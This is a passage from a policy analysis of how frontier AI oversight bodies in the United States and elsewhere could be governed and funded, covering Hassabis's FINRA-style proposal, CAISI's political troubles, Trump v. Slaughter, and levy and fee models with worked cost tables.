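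SLCG advises law firms that work on securities cases, so it may benefit from finding bad brokers. None of these critics shows that a government agency would have done better with the same firms. But Bennett knew the cases, and others can repeat SLCG's count.

### Hassabis's proposal and the developers' own plan

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would be a public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation much like FINRA, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. Developers would at first submit new models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

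The body would choose the benchmarks that define a frontier model and update its tests, perhaps every quarter. It would consult developers when writing the first tests and later build secret ones, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Models below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities, would be exempt. If the danger seemed serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

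Hassabis wants independent technical experts and open-source representatives on the board. He does not say how many seats they would hold, who would appoint them or who could dismiss them, although these details largely determine whether a board is independent. He wants the body to start work before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

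Among rivals, Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, according to Kahn. He also cites a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with help from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that would put the body under the SEC. The SEC is a convenient choice because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them, but its expertise is in securities.

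Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who runs the safety non-profit LawZero, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a clear, precise plan for making the tests mandatory. Other critics rejected the whole approach. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner said self-regulation "is not viable" because conflicts of interest are unavoidable.

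Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom formerly advised American government agencies on AI, think a body of this kind reporting to the SEC could be reasonable, but they have concerns about its design. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a problem FINRA has never had. Its tests would also produce findings that are national security secrets, and if intelligence agencies took control of these, the body could become an informal branch of those agencies. Foreign allies would hesitate to accept standards from an American body that American companies fund.

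The first recommendation is to divide the work. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, without any industry money. Companies could pay for testing tools that every evaluator would use, and the evaluations would be kept separate from both the definitions and the tools. This would stop a developer from paying for the definition of safety that its own model has to meet. The drawback is that the organisation writing the definitions would have less contact with the people who know the newest models, and could fall behind.

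Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since gone ahead with their Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. Stan reports that they first wanted a federal supervisor, but a draft executive order for one did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies have considered several well-known people to be the authority's chief executive.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
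|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight, agency not named | None |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives, numbers not given | Not announced |
| Must companies take part? | Yes, by law | Not at first, later as a condition of US release | No law requires it |
| Strongest penalty | Expulsion from the industry, subject to SEC review | No release in the United States, once tests are mandatory | Not announced |

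The Authority would therefore copy FINRA's industry funding and standard-setting without the supervision that gives FINRA its power. A brokerage that disagrees with FINRA has to obey or appeal, whereas a developer could presumably leave the Authority. The Authority may also find it harder to organise a slowdown, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. American courts have exempted some agreements between financial firms because the SEC supervised them, but the Authority has no such supervisor.

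It could still be useful. Insurers and large customers might insist on its certificates, and a legislature could later make its standards compulsory. Much would depend on whether the companies gave outsiders a majority on the board before its first difficult case.

### The White House accord

The Trump administration has meanwhile relied on promises. In September 2026 the president asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a safety accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. The six companies that signed it agreed in December to hire their external auditors by the end of that month.

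According to Stan, the companies accepted three deadlines besides the January one for internal standards. By 31 December, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The companies agreed the dates with the administration's AI task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chairman, leads the task force.

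Each company will choose its own auditor, and none of the five commitments requires it to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. By early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether companies kept their commitments, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, were already selecting outside evaluators and developing their own audit systems in September while calling for independent checks, International Business Times UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) reports.

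The board committee is the most promising part, because directors who do not run the business have less reason to hide a bad report. American financial auditing offers a precedent. Managers used to choose the auditors of their own accounts, and the profession largely regulated itself. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, a 2002 law required listed companies to let independent directors choose the auditor, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. The accord gives independent directors a weaker role, since they are to review compliance but need not choose the auditor. It also has no public inspectors to check whether the auditors do their job well.

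### Capture by the industry

A body is captured when it serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Capture may begin before the body exists, if large companies shape the rules so that smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. It can also develop over the years, as staff come to depend on the companies for information, money or their next job.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration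 in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Sacks has repeated the charge since, most recently against Amodei's November plan.

The economic argument behind the charge is sound, because many compliance costs are fixed. If paperwork and testing for one model cost $20 million a year, a developer with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%.

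Exempting small developers solves most of this problem. Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier, and California's SB 27 would cover only the companies that spend the most on frontier research. An exemption does less for a company that has nearly caught up with the leaders, which is the kind of competitor they have most reason to fear. Public money could pay for such a company's first tests.

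Fortune (2026) responded to Sacks by pointing out that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation and medicines do, but this only partly answers his objection, because a regulated industry can thrive even if few new companies manage to enter it.

Another reply is that a company's motives do not settle whether its proposal is good. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), by July 2026 Amodei, Altman and Hassabis broadly agreed on outside testing before release, and on bodies that set standards, certify compliance and can limit access to dangerous models. In December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that the three men's companies had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. Competitors might agree because they see the same danger or because they would all gain from fewer newcomers. Legislators can learn more from a proposal's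 text than from speculation about motives. They can ask what it would cost the company that wrote it, and whether that company would have a say in who gets certified.

Sacks argued in September 2026 that AI companies should be disciplined by product liability lawsuits over harm instead of an approval regime, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The European Union's new rules on strict product liability take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability has the advantage of requiring no specialised agency that companies could capture. But it works only after the harm, and only against a company that can pay. A start-up worth $200 million that caused a $50 billion accident could pay for at most 0.4% of the damage.

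Sacks has also said that Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI. This fits poorly with his warnings, because a self-regulatory organisation gives the industry more influence than any government agency would. Of the five forms, self-regulatory organisations and auditors hired by developers are the most exposed to capture. Fear of capture is a good reason not to let the leading companies design their regulator, but it gives little support to self-regulation.

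Outsiders can check for capture as SLCG did with FINRA, by using public records to identify which companies deserved penalties and comparing that list with the penalties the body imposed. This requires incident reports and past decisions to be public. Other warning signs are penalties that fall mostly on small developers and standards that match what the largest companies already do.

### Control by the government

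A body with no ties to industry can still lose its independence to the government. CAISI's experience in 2026 shows how quickly this can happen to a unit inside a ministry.

In April the administration appointed a new director, Collin Burns, but removed him within days, and Chris Fall took over. Kahn reports that the administration removed Burns because he had once worked for Anthropic. The administration was also in open conflict with Anthropic, whose products the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk, so the removal may not have been only a precaution against capture. Officials could have dealt with a genuine conflict of interest before appointing Burns, or by keeping him out of decisions about his former employer.

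On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. He directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. One of them, the director of the National Security Agency, would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. By the end of the month, CAISI had reportedly been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

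Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House on 30 June to ask that CAISI resume publishing its research. In his letter, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that open findings help other researchers and strengthen American companies. He pointed out that CAISI had published serious security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which helped businesses avoid them. The centre had stopped publishing even though some of its research suited the government's policy on China.

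Fall resigned in July after about three months, without a public explanation. CAISI was thought to have lost influence in a struggle within the administration over who should lead on AI. The head of its parent institute also became its acting director. By August members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

Then, in the autumn, the administration asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in the ABC News report. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the request. Critics fear that political staff could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry.

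Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding. But since CAISI no longer publishes, outsiders can't compare earlier and later versions, and a researcher whose work had been softened would have to leak the work to prove the change. An informal reporting line makes changes even harder to prove, because it leaves few documents for Congress or a court to demand.

Others argue that, under the new arrangement, closeness to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It could use both, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A warning sent straight to the White House may also get a quicker response than one that passes through the Commerce Department. These are good reasons to give the centre's head regular access to the president, but they don't justify stopping the centre from publishing. An adviser whose influence depends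 on the president's favour also has a reason to avoid giving him bad news.

Political control can also be defended on principle. An order to stop a model may cost a company billions and deny the public a useful product, so voters should be able to punish whoever gives it. This argument applies to decisions about how much risk to accept, but not to factual questions such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon, because the answer doesn't depend on who is in office. A government can therefore make the decisions itself and leave the factual findings to people it cannot easily dismiss.

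### What protection American law allows

The United States long protected the heads of some agencies from dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms. By statute, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these grounds. He told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

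On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three (*Trump v. Slaughter*). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. People who use that power on the president's behalf must answer to the president, and they do so only if the president can remove them at will. The Court held that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, investigates businesses, judges cases against them and sues in federal court. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had protected FTC commissioners from removal at will for 90 years.

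The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar protections, which now look precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). If an AI regulator could write rules, fine developers or block models, the president could almost certainly fire its leaders without cause, as at the FTC. The same is probably true of the SEC, which would leave a self-regulatory organisation under the SEC with a supervisor exposed to the same presidential control.

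The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld protection for the central bank's governors by five votes to four, according to the Troutman Energy Report (2026). Roberts relied on a distinct historical tradition going back to the first national banks. The three dissenting justices in *Slaughter* asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should have this exemption. AI oversight has no comparable history, so a new body to oversee AI is unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

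A second gap in the ruling may help founders more. Roberts wrote that not every office created by Congress comes with executive power, and he contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may assist Congress in its own work. A body that tests models and publishes the results, without punishing anybody, might fit that description, and Congress might then be able to protect its head from dismissal. The Court expressly declined to say where the boundary between the two kinds of power lies, so founders can reasonably hope for this protection, but the law is not settled.

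Congress already has a body of this type, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes on its behalf. Its head serves for 15 years, and the president cannot remove him or her. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that the head may not execute laws, because Congress controls his or her removal. An AI testing office on the same pattern could publish its findings and brief legislators, but another agency would have to act on the findings. This is another argument for separating testing from enforcement, besides the effect on developers' cooperation. The office would still need access to the models, and to get it might have to rely on the power of congressional committees to demand evidence.

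Congress can still influence a full regulator's appointments and procedures, and the Congressional Research Service lists several ways to do so. The Senate can refuse to confirm unsuitable nominees. A law can require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) before the agency acts, or a supermajority (more than a simple majority of votes). On a commission divided between the parties, a supermajority rule would mean that the president's party needs at least one vote from the other side. The Service warns that such rules may slow an agency down or prevent it from acting at all.

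That risk depends on how the agency's powers work. If a commission of five needs a quorum of four, a president can leave it unable to act by firing two members. If the commission has to approve each model before release, developers then cannot release anything new, and they will press the president to fill the seats. If developers may release models unless the commission objects, it can no longer stop them, and the industry might welcome the dismissals.

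Sunstein would give his proposed AI commission five members and sees a good argument for making it independent. He thinks Congress probably can no longer do so, though he does not rule it out. He suggests the president might publicly promise to dismiss members only for good cause. No court would enforce the promise, as he acknowledges, and the next president would not have made it, but breaking it would at least attract attention.

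### Safeguards to write into the law

Most countries have no equivalent of the *Slaughter* ruling, and their legislatures can protect an oversight body much more firmly than the US Congress can, but each of the usual safeguards can fail in a known way.

Long fixed terms help protect a body's leaders from a government that wants to replace them quickly. On a board of five with evenly spaced vacancies, a government that lasts four years will fill four seats if terms last five years, about three if they last seven, and two if they last ten. Of these, only the ten-year term prevents one government from choosing the majority. But AI changes so fast that a member's expertise may be out of date by the end of a term that long. Fixed terms also cannot stop members from resigning under pressure or a government from leaving seats empty. A body should therefore publish how long each post has been vacant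 or held by a temporary appointee.

A law can also list the acceptable reasons for dismissal and require the government to put its reasons in writing. The dispute is then about whether the stated reason is true. When Trump tried to remove Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook, he cited allegations about her mortgage applications, which she denied. The courts kept her in office while she fought the case, *Trump v. Cook*. According to the ABA Journal, Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before upheld an injunction against a president's removal of an executive officer. The law should therefore specify who judges the evidence and let the official stay in post until they have decided.

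A government that cannot dismiss the head of an oversight body can still give the body's work to others. The June 2026 executive order gave classified testing to other agencies without abolishing CAISI. Founders can make this harder by listing the body's tasks in the statute. One warning sign is that officials elsewhere test the most important models while the body keeps its name and staff.

The right to publish matters most for a body that only does research, since its influence depends on others knowing its findings. The law could require it to publish each evaluation within, say, 60 days, and let ministers remove only details that would help an attacker. Governments usually get around such a right by using secrecy rules to classify the whole report. The body could partly remedy this by publishing a list of every model it has tested, with the date and a note of anything withheld. If it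 tested twelve models in a year and published three reports, anyone could ask about the other nine. Outsiders had no such list after CAISI stopped publishing.

If the legislature has a role in appointments, a government cannot simply install an ally. A committee can question nominees in public about their investments, past employers and views on publication, and reject them. This works poorly when the governing party also controls the legislature, or when companies have donated heavily to both sides. It can also produce deadlock, which leaves the government's temporary appointee in charge until the dispute ends. A statute can limit temporary appointments to a few months and then pass the job to a named senior member of the body's staff, so the government gains nothing from delay.

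## Paying for it without giving the payer control

Anyone who pays for an oversight body can threaten to stop, whether a company that dislikes a finding or a government embarrassed by it. Founders need to know how much money the body requires and then arrange the payments so that no payer can use them to influence its work.

### What a capable body costs

The most detailed public cost estimate is for CAISI. In May 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated what the centre would need to carry out its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A centre that ran only basic evaluations and wrote baseline standards would cost $26 million a year. One equipped to carry out all the tasks would cost up to $84 million a year.

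IFP starts by estimating the cost of each technical post at roughly $350,000, which is a senior government salary of $195,200 multiplied by about 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. It then splits the equipped centre's work into four parts.

| Work | Yearly cost | Posts at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
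| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | about 150 |

IFP adds one support employee for every six to ten technical staff. At the same cost per post, this brings the total to $57–61 million. Overheads add 10%, raising it to $63–67 million. Outside contracts add a further 10% of that sum and computing 8%, for a final total of $74–79 million. The total based on the published percentages is therefore $5–10 million below $84 million, which is best read as an upper estimate.

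The number of technical posts and the cost of each affect the total most, because IFP calculates everything else as a percentage of them. If each post cost $500,000, the centre would need about $110 million. Hiring one support employee for every six technical staff, instead of every ten, would add only $4.5 million.

Computing costs are harder to predict. IFP's 8% comes to about $5 million, but IFP also points out that evaluators have to experiment with the software around a model to find out the most the model can do. If computing cost half as much as staff and overheads, the total would rise by more than $25 million. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, a research laboratory, will get £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The lab's work differs from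 CAISI's, but its funding suggests that heavy use of frontier models can cost more than everything else a laboratory buys.

The government's plans support IFP's overall cost per employee. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes a $16.05 million expansion of CAISI with 34 new posts, or about $472,000 per post with all costs included. IFP's percentages work out to $454,000. However, NIST plans lower salaries than IFP does and a larger share of spending on contracts and equipment.

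### What the American and British bodies receive

CAISI has had much less than either of IFP's estimates. For 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, including "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The wording guarantees CAISI no minimum. CAISI also had a $10 million loan for 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for government computing projects. IFP therefore puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million.

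For 2027 the administration requested $27 million, roughly the cost of IFP's limited centre. In June, NIST officials told an advisory committee that the figure was $28 million (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). House members who wanted more were constrained by a spending ceiling of $20 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, but Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law.

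Transformer reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while ABC News reports about eight times, because they use different figures for CAISI. Transformer counts the loan and uses $15 million, whereas ABC News uses the $10 million appropriation. Both comparisons imply that AISI receives $80–90 million a year, or about £60–67 million, so an equipped CAISI would be about as large as AISI.

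In October 2026 HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI but didn't say how many years the money covers. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts the sum at $161 million. If spread over three years, the money would add £40 million a year, an increase of about 60%.

IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to AISI. That looks too high. American federal spending is about four times British public spending, so matching AISI's $80–90 million would take roughly $350 million. IFP may have counted several years of British funding as one year's.

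### Six sources of money

| Source | Who can cut it | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | The legislature and the government | No company pays the body | The government can punish an unwelcome finding |
| Levy on developers | The legislature, or a court that rejects the method | Income can grow with the industry | Payers lobby for a small budget |
| Fee per review | Developers, by submitting fewer models | Those who create the work pay for it | Pressure to review quickly |
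| Payment by the audited company | That company | Needs no new law | The auditor wants to keep the client |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Free of both industry and government | Grants end, and donors have interests of their own |
| Pooled fund that assigns evaluators | Its members, if joining is voluntary | The company does not choose its evaluator | Companies may control the fund |

An appropriation avoids relying on companies for money but gives the government strong control over the budget. The 2027 request would cut NIST's budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, and CAISI's expansion is the only increase in it. A president with other priorities could reverse that increase in the next budget. Senior officials can also move money within NIST or draw on a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses. IFP recommends both as ways to help CAISI quickly, but if officials can add money without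 Congress, they may be able to remove it just as easily.

Paying for a task also doesn't ensure that it gets done. The 2027 request includes $5 million for research on frontier models and for publishing evaluations of them, with a promise of eight published reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it. CAISI has since stopped publishing its findings.

An oversight body funded by industry avoids the yearly budget fight. Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, an opinion piece, argues that fees on members could pay for evaluators and testing equipment without waiting for Congress. Hassabis wants industry to fund his proposed standards body because the body will need expensive talent and computing, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). But fees provide secure income only if companies cannot avoid paying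 them, as is the case with FINRA's.

Philanthropy has paid for much of the early work by non-profit evaluators. This funding lets them criticise both companies and governments, but *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls it unpredictable and too small for the job. Donors may also own shares in a developer. The EPIC Act, a bill that IFP supports, would create a foundation through which philanthropies and companies could pay for CAISI's fellowships and partnerships. If the bill passes, the foundation should publish every gift and refuse any money from developers that would fund people who test their models.

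### New York's levy

New York has passed a levy on AI developers that takes effect on 1 January 2027 and funds a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer of frontier models must pay if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The department divides the office's full costs among these companies "in pro rata shares". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the provision was added late and was not in earlier versions of the bill or in California's law.

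The state can recover unpaid charges. It can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file the required disclosure statement, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. That is $365,000 a year, a small sum for a large developer. The stronger sanction bars a developer that hasn't paid from building, releasing or running a frontier model in New York.

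The levy has two weak points. President Trump has told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm DWT thinks New York's could be a prime target. If a court struck down the whole law, the office would lose its income along with its powers. The Act also does not define "pro rata". The department could divide the costs by revenue, by number of users or equally, and each choice would favour different companies.

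### Europe's fee on large platforms

The European Union has had trouble with exactly this kind of detail. Its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, makes the largest platforms pay for their own supervision. The Commission estimates the cost and divides it according to each service's average monthly users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income, meaning its profit after costs and taxes, for the previous year. For a company with one platform, the basic fee is the smaller of these two amounts:

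*C* × *u* / *U*   and   0.0005 × *P*

Here *C* is the total cost of supervision, *u* is the platform's number of users, *U* is the total for all the platforms, and *P* is the company's profit. If the limit reduces one company's fee, the Commission spreads the shortfall over the others.

Suppose supervision costs €12 million, and three platforms have 300 million, 200 million and 100 million users. If fees depended only on user numbers, they would pay €6 million, €4 million and €2 million. If the smallest platform makes a loss, it pays nothing and the other two pay €7.2 million and €4.8 million. With fees capped at 0.05% of profit, those two would need profits of at least €14.4 billion and €9.6 billion to owe that much. Meta and TikTok complained that the fee burdened profitable companies and exempted loss-making rivals with many users, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee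 Court Battle*.

The Commission set the first fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in November 2023. TikTok and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, both sued, and in September 2025 the General Court of the European Union ruled for them in separate cases (*TikTok Technology v Commission*, 2025, is TikTok's). The court held that the Commission should have set out its method for counting users in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and member states can block, rather than in the individual decisions that set the fees (ruling quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025).

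The companies gained little money from their victory. The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and it left the 2023 fees in place for up to 12 months after the judgments became final while the Commission corrected its method. Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). Even so, the mistake let two of the most powerful supervised companies win a case against their supervisor. New York could avoid a similar dispute by adopting a formal rule for dividing the costs before it sends the first bills.

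Europe's profit-based limit on fees would also work badly if applied to AI developers. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026). Anthropic told investors that it made an adjusted profit in the same quarter (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026). If their full-year results followed the same pattern, a fee limited by profit would charge Anthropic but not OpenAI. Revenue is a fairer basis, because examining a developer's models costs as much when the developer is losing money.

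### Drug-review fees and what they changed

American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products since 1992. A company pays more than $4 million to submit a new drug that needs clinical data, whether or not the agency approves it. Companies also pay a yearly charge for each approved prescription drug. Since 2018 the yearly charges have supplied 80% of fee income and application fees 20%, so a year with few applications does not sharply cut the agency's budget. Fees now pay for about two thirds of the agency's work on human medicines.

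The FDA may collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own funding for the agency above a set minimum, so industry money can't entirely replace public money. But the law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. The main goals are deadlines, such as acting on 90% of standard applications within ten months.

Reviews became much faster, but researchers have disagreed about whether drugs became less safe. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt and colleagues, 2005) found no significant difference in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons before and after the fees began. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in those last weeks were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff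 disputed some of its data. The studies can both be right, since a rise in hurried decisions may be too small to show in the overall withdrawal rate.

The deadlines that came with the money may therefore have done more harm than the money itself. An AI body funded by review fees would face the same pressure to work quickly, and probably more of it, because developers replace their models much faster than drug companies replace their drugs. If the body cost $84 million a year and reviewed 20 models, it would have to charge $4.2 million per review, close to the fee for a drug application. That would be 4.2% of revenue for a start-up with sales of $100 million. If developers submitted only 12 models, the body would be short of almost $34 million. Developers could cause such a shortfall by presenting new models as minor updates.

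### When the examined company pays

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Koivula and Tlaie write that when signs of fraud appeared, Andersen ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001 and Andersen in 2002.

Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. It mattered far more to the Houston office that did the audit, and to the partners whose careers depended on the account. A rule capping each client at, say, 10% of an auditor's income would therefore have missed the problem. Regulators should also ask how much each client matters to the team that signs the report.

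Credit ratings provide better evidence that payment changes judgements. Nguyen and colleagues consider them the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later failed.

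Bad ratings alone do not prove that the fees caused them, because the agencies may have misjudged the housing market. The early 1970s allow a cleaner comparison, because Moody's began to charge borrowers in 1970 while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged borrowers. After Standard & Poor's began to charge them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

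The six companies in the White House accord will choose and presumably pay their own AI auditors. These auditors will get even less feedback on their judgments than credit analysts, who can at least find out years later which borrowers failed to repay. If an AI auditor overlooks a weakness, the mistake may come to light only through an accident, or never. Honest auditors will still find real faults, but outsiders will have trouble telling honest auditors from lenient ones.

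The 2002 law that followed the Enron scandal also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Under the same law, companies listed on the stock market pay most of the costs of the public board that inspects audit firms, in proportion to their market value. The audit firms themselves pay only small fees, so none of them can weaken the board by withholding money. An AI body could similarly charge large business customers, who want reliable models and have less reason than developers to prefer lenient tests, but it would have many more bills to collect.

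### A fund that assigns the evaluators

Koivula and Tlaie propose that companies pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spent between $19 billion and $100 billion, this came to roughly $10–50 million each, similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. The non-profit would also decide who qualifies as an evaluator and rotate evaluators after a set period. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel.

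A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in Duflo and colleagues' *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), gives strong evidence for this approach. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. For some factories, the researchers and the state regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

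The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement cannot be credited to the central pool alone. The repeated measurements may have mattered as much. AI evaluators would find these harder to copy, because repeating an evaluation requires access to the same version of the model, but the fund should still pay for some repeats. If it commissioned 40 evaluations a year at $1 million each and repeated one in ten, the repeats would add $4 million a year, and no evaluator would know in advance which results a second team would check.

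Capital spending is an awkward basis for contributions because some developers rent their computers. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026)). It might owe little if the fund counted only computers a company owns. If rented ones counted too, a contribution of 0.05% of the spending up to 2030 would be $226 million, or more than $50 million a year.

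The plan also relies on companies to join. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry group, provide the first money and gather the founding members. The fund could then start without a new law, but a company could leave after a bad evaluation. The evaluators would be safe from that threat only if membership became compulsory.

### Dividing $84 million among the developers

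Suppose a legislature creates an $84 million body and funds it with a levy on revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). The table first divides the cost between these two companies. It then adds Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, and counts all their revenue, including advertising. Their annual results for 2025 showed revenue of roughly $200 billion for Meta and $400 billion for Alphabet.

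| Company | Yearly revenue | Levy if only two companies pay | Levy if all four pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $400 billion | None | $46.0 million (55%) |
| Meta | $200 billion | None | $23.0 million (27%) |
| Anthropic | $81 billion | $51.9 million (62%) | $9.3 million (11%) |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | $32.1 million (38%) | $5.7 million (7%) |
| Levy as a share of each payer's revenue | | 0.064% | 0.011% |

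The levy is tiny either way, and Anthropic would earn back even its larger bill in less than six hours. But Anthropic would pay over five times as much on one basis as on the other, so the companies would fight harder over the basis of the levy than over the size of the budget. A levy on all of Alphabet's sales would charge its advertising business for AI oversight, while a levy on AI sales alone would require Alphabet to say how much of its advertising revenue comes from AI, which it would have an interest in understating.

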